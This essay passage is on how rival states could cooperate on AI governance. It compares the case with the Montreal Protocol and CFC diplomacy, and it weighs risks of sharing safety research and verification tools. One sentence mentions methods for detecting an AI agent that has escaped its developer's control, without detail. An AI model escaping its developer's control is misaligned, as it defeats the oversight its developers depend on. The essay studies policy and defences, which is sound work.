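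In a deal that trades technology for safety measures, either side can cheat. The recipient can take the chips and then expel the inspectors, or the supplier can cut off the technology once the safety measures are in place. Small instalments reduce both temptations. If a package worth 12 points arrives all at once, a recipient that then stops complying keeps all 12. If it arrives in 12 monthly parts, a recipient that cheats after the first keeps only 1. The supplier also receives compliance one month at a time, so it gains less by cheating early. But chips keep working after a deal collapses, whereas online access to a model stops, so suppliers will prefer to offer access and recipients will ask for chips.

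Safety technology is the easiest thing to share with a rival, because the giver also benefits when the rival uses it. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A method for detecting an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control might also be suitable for sharing.

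### The Montreal Protocol

Governments combined several of these approaches in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The negotiations began with much suspicion about commercial motives.

In 1978, the United States banned all "nonessential" CFC aerosols, which cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by more than 90%. The European Community, the largest producer and exporter, waited until 1980 and then required a cut of only 30%, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). DuPont and other US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the American ban (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997), while European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

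DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought regulation for years before supporting international limits in September 1986. European producers feared that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. They were partly right. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making the leading alternative. Maxwell and Briscoe find that it expected higher profits from substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs and could compete only if governments restricted the old products. But DuPont had stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, so it was hardly following a long-standing plan.

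American negotiators were also suspicious. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, recalls in his testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that company executives often served on European delegations. His team once found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

The American aerosol ban did not make Europeans trust DuPont, which suggests that self-restraint alone may not be enough. But the ban protected the United States from the charge of a double standard. Militello (2019) argues in *The Battle of Montreal* that the Reagan administration used the Montreal Protocol to extend to other countries a level of protection that the US already enforced at home.

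Shared science helped ease the suspicion because it gave Europeans a reason to act that didn't depend on American motives. From 1984, about 150 scientists from various countries worked on a joint assessment of the ozone layer. Americans led it, but the European Commission and Germany's research ministry were among the sponsors. Benedick calls an accepted body of data "the prerequisite for a political solution", though he was speaking to senators about the value of science and may have slightly overstated it. The evidence was still incomplete when governments signed the treaty, and scientists did not firmly link CFCs to measured ozone loss until March 1988. The treaty therefore set up international expert panels to review the evidence regularly, and governments later expanded its list from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

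After the aerosol ban, countries that did nothing had gained sales. Article 4 of the protocol addressed this problem by requiring members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. A producer could no longer profit by staying out and selling to members. The import ban also gave European companies the same opportunity as DuPont to develop substitutes and sell them in a protected market.

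Poorer countries had a different complaint. They suspected that rich countries were protecting themselves at the expense of other people's access to refrigerators. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In 1990 the members responded with money instead of assurances, agreeing to create the first global environmental fund of its kind to help poorer countries pay for the change.

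DuPont's motive mattered less as the treaty developed. Nobody had to establish that the company was sincere, because Europeans could examine the science themselves and compete for the new market. By 2010, countries had phased out 98% of the ozone-depleting substances, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

### Where AI differs from CFCs

The ozone negotiators could offer industry a substitute, since refrigerators can run on other coolants and companies had conceded by the time of the talks that they could develop alternatives within five years. A country that gives up a powerful AI model has no safer replacement that is equally useful. The nearest equivalent would be a model that its developer could show was safe without making it much less capable. Companies that were good at developing such models would gain from strict rules, as DuPont did, and might lobby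 for them.

CFCs also had little military value. Defence industries used them, but replacing them did not make an army weaker than its rivals. A limit on the most advanced AI models could affect intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, so a state that suspects cheating has to worry about its security as well as lost sales.

The other large difference is that secret AI training is harder to detect than illegal CFC production. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists can measure them in parts per trillion, so illegal production on a large scale would eventually show up in air that any country can sample. A secretly trained model leaves no such trace. AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because the factories that make advanced chips are few and very hard to hide. A treaty could follow the approach of Article 4 and deny chips to countries that refuse monitoring. However, China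 would see this as another American export control unless US data centres were monitored in the same way.

### Research that rivals could share

Evidence that both sides produced together helped with the Montreal Protocol, but joint research on AI safety can also make AI more capable. For example, a common training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers makes models both safer and more useful. Calling a project "safety research" is therefore not enough to decide whether a rival should see it.

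Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint project. Could it advance dangerous capabilities everywhere? Could it help the rival more than oneself? Could it expose secrets? Could it give a hostile partner a chance to do damage? They apply these to four areas of research:

| Area | Main danger | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | A partner hides a backdoor in the tool or learns how a data centre is protected | Develop the tool in public and reward people who find flaws |
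| Protocols and best practices | A state bends the standard to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computers to build stronger models | Share software for running tests, not computing power |
| Testing of models | Ways to draw out a model's full ability also improve it, and tests for cyberattacks expose secrets | Study whether tests are reliable, or test for false and biased answers |

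They judge verification methods and protocols the easiest to share, though they don't advise against working on the other two. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but the reasoning is persuasive. A better method of hashing network traffic doesn't make anyone's model smarter, and both governments would have more confidence in a gateway that their own engineers had helped design. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States similarly ran a joint experiment on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

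A common definition of an AI incident would also be a good subject, because neither side would have to disclose anything to write it.

### Delay and espionage

Critics object that a rival can use talks to gain time. During the ozone dispute of the 1970s, for example, the chemical company DuPont asked American officials to wait two or three years for better science, while promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger. A government could likewise discuss definitions for years while its laboratories rapidly develop more advanced AI.

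Talks delay a government only if it puts off action while they last. Washington could keep its chip controls and Beijing could keep its draft export rules until an agreement took effect, so neither would lose anything by meeting. A fixed date for each stage would also help, because a missed deadline is easier to recognise than bad faith.

States can also capture standards. WTO rules encourage members to use international standards instead of national ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have pushed standards through a UN telecommunications body and then used these rules as cover to impose them on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is more the exception than the rule. The dispute over the NSA's ciphers suggests that other delegates can resist, since they refused to approve designs that the agency wouldn't fully explain. An AI testing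 standard could likewise start by requiring whoever proposes a test to show how it works.

Espionage is the hardest objection to answer, because any inspection or meeting will leak some information. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with this by limiting in advance what an observer could learn. Members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or insist on supplying its own plane. Cankaya's gateway is similar in that it lets the operator see everything that reaches the verifier.

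Meetings between researchers are harder to control than a sensor. Meetings about published work add less risk than they seem to, because American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. An intelligence officer could still use a conference to recruit someone, so each government would have to vet and brief its own delegates, as it presumably already does for other sensitive meetings.
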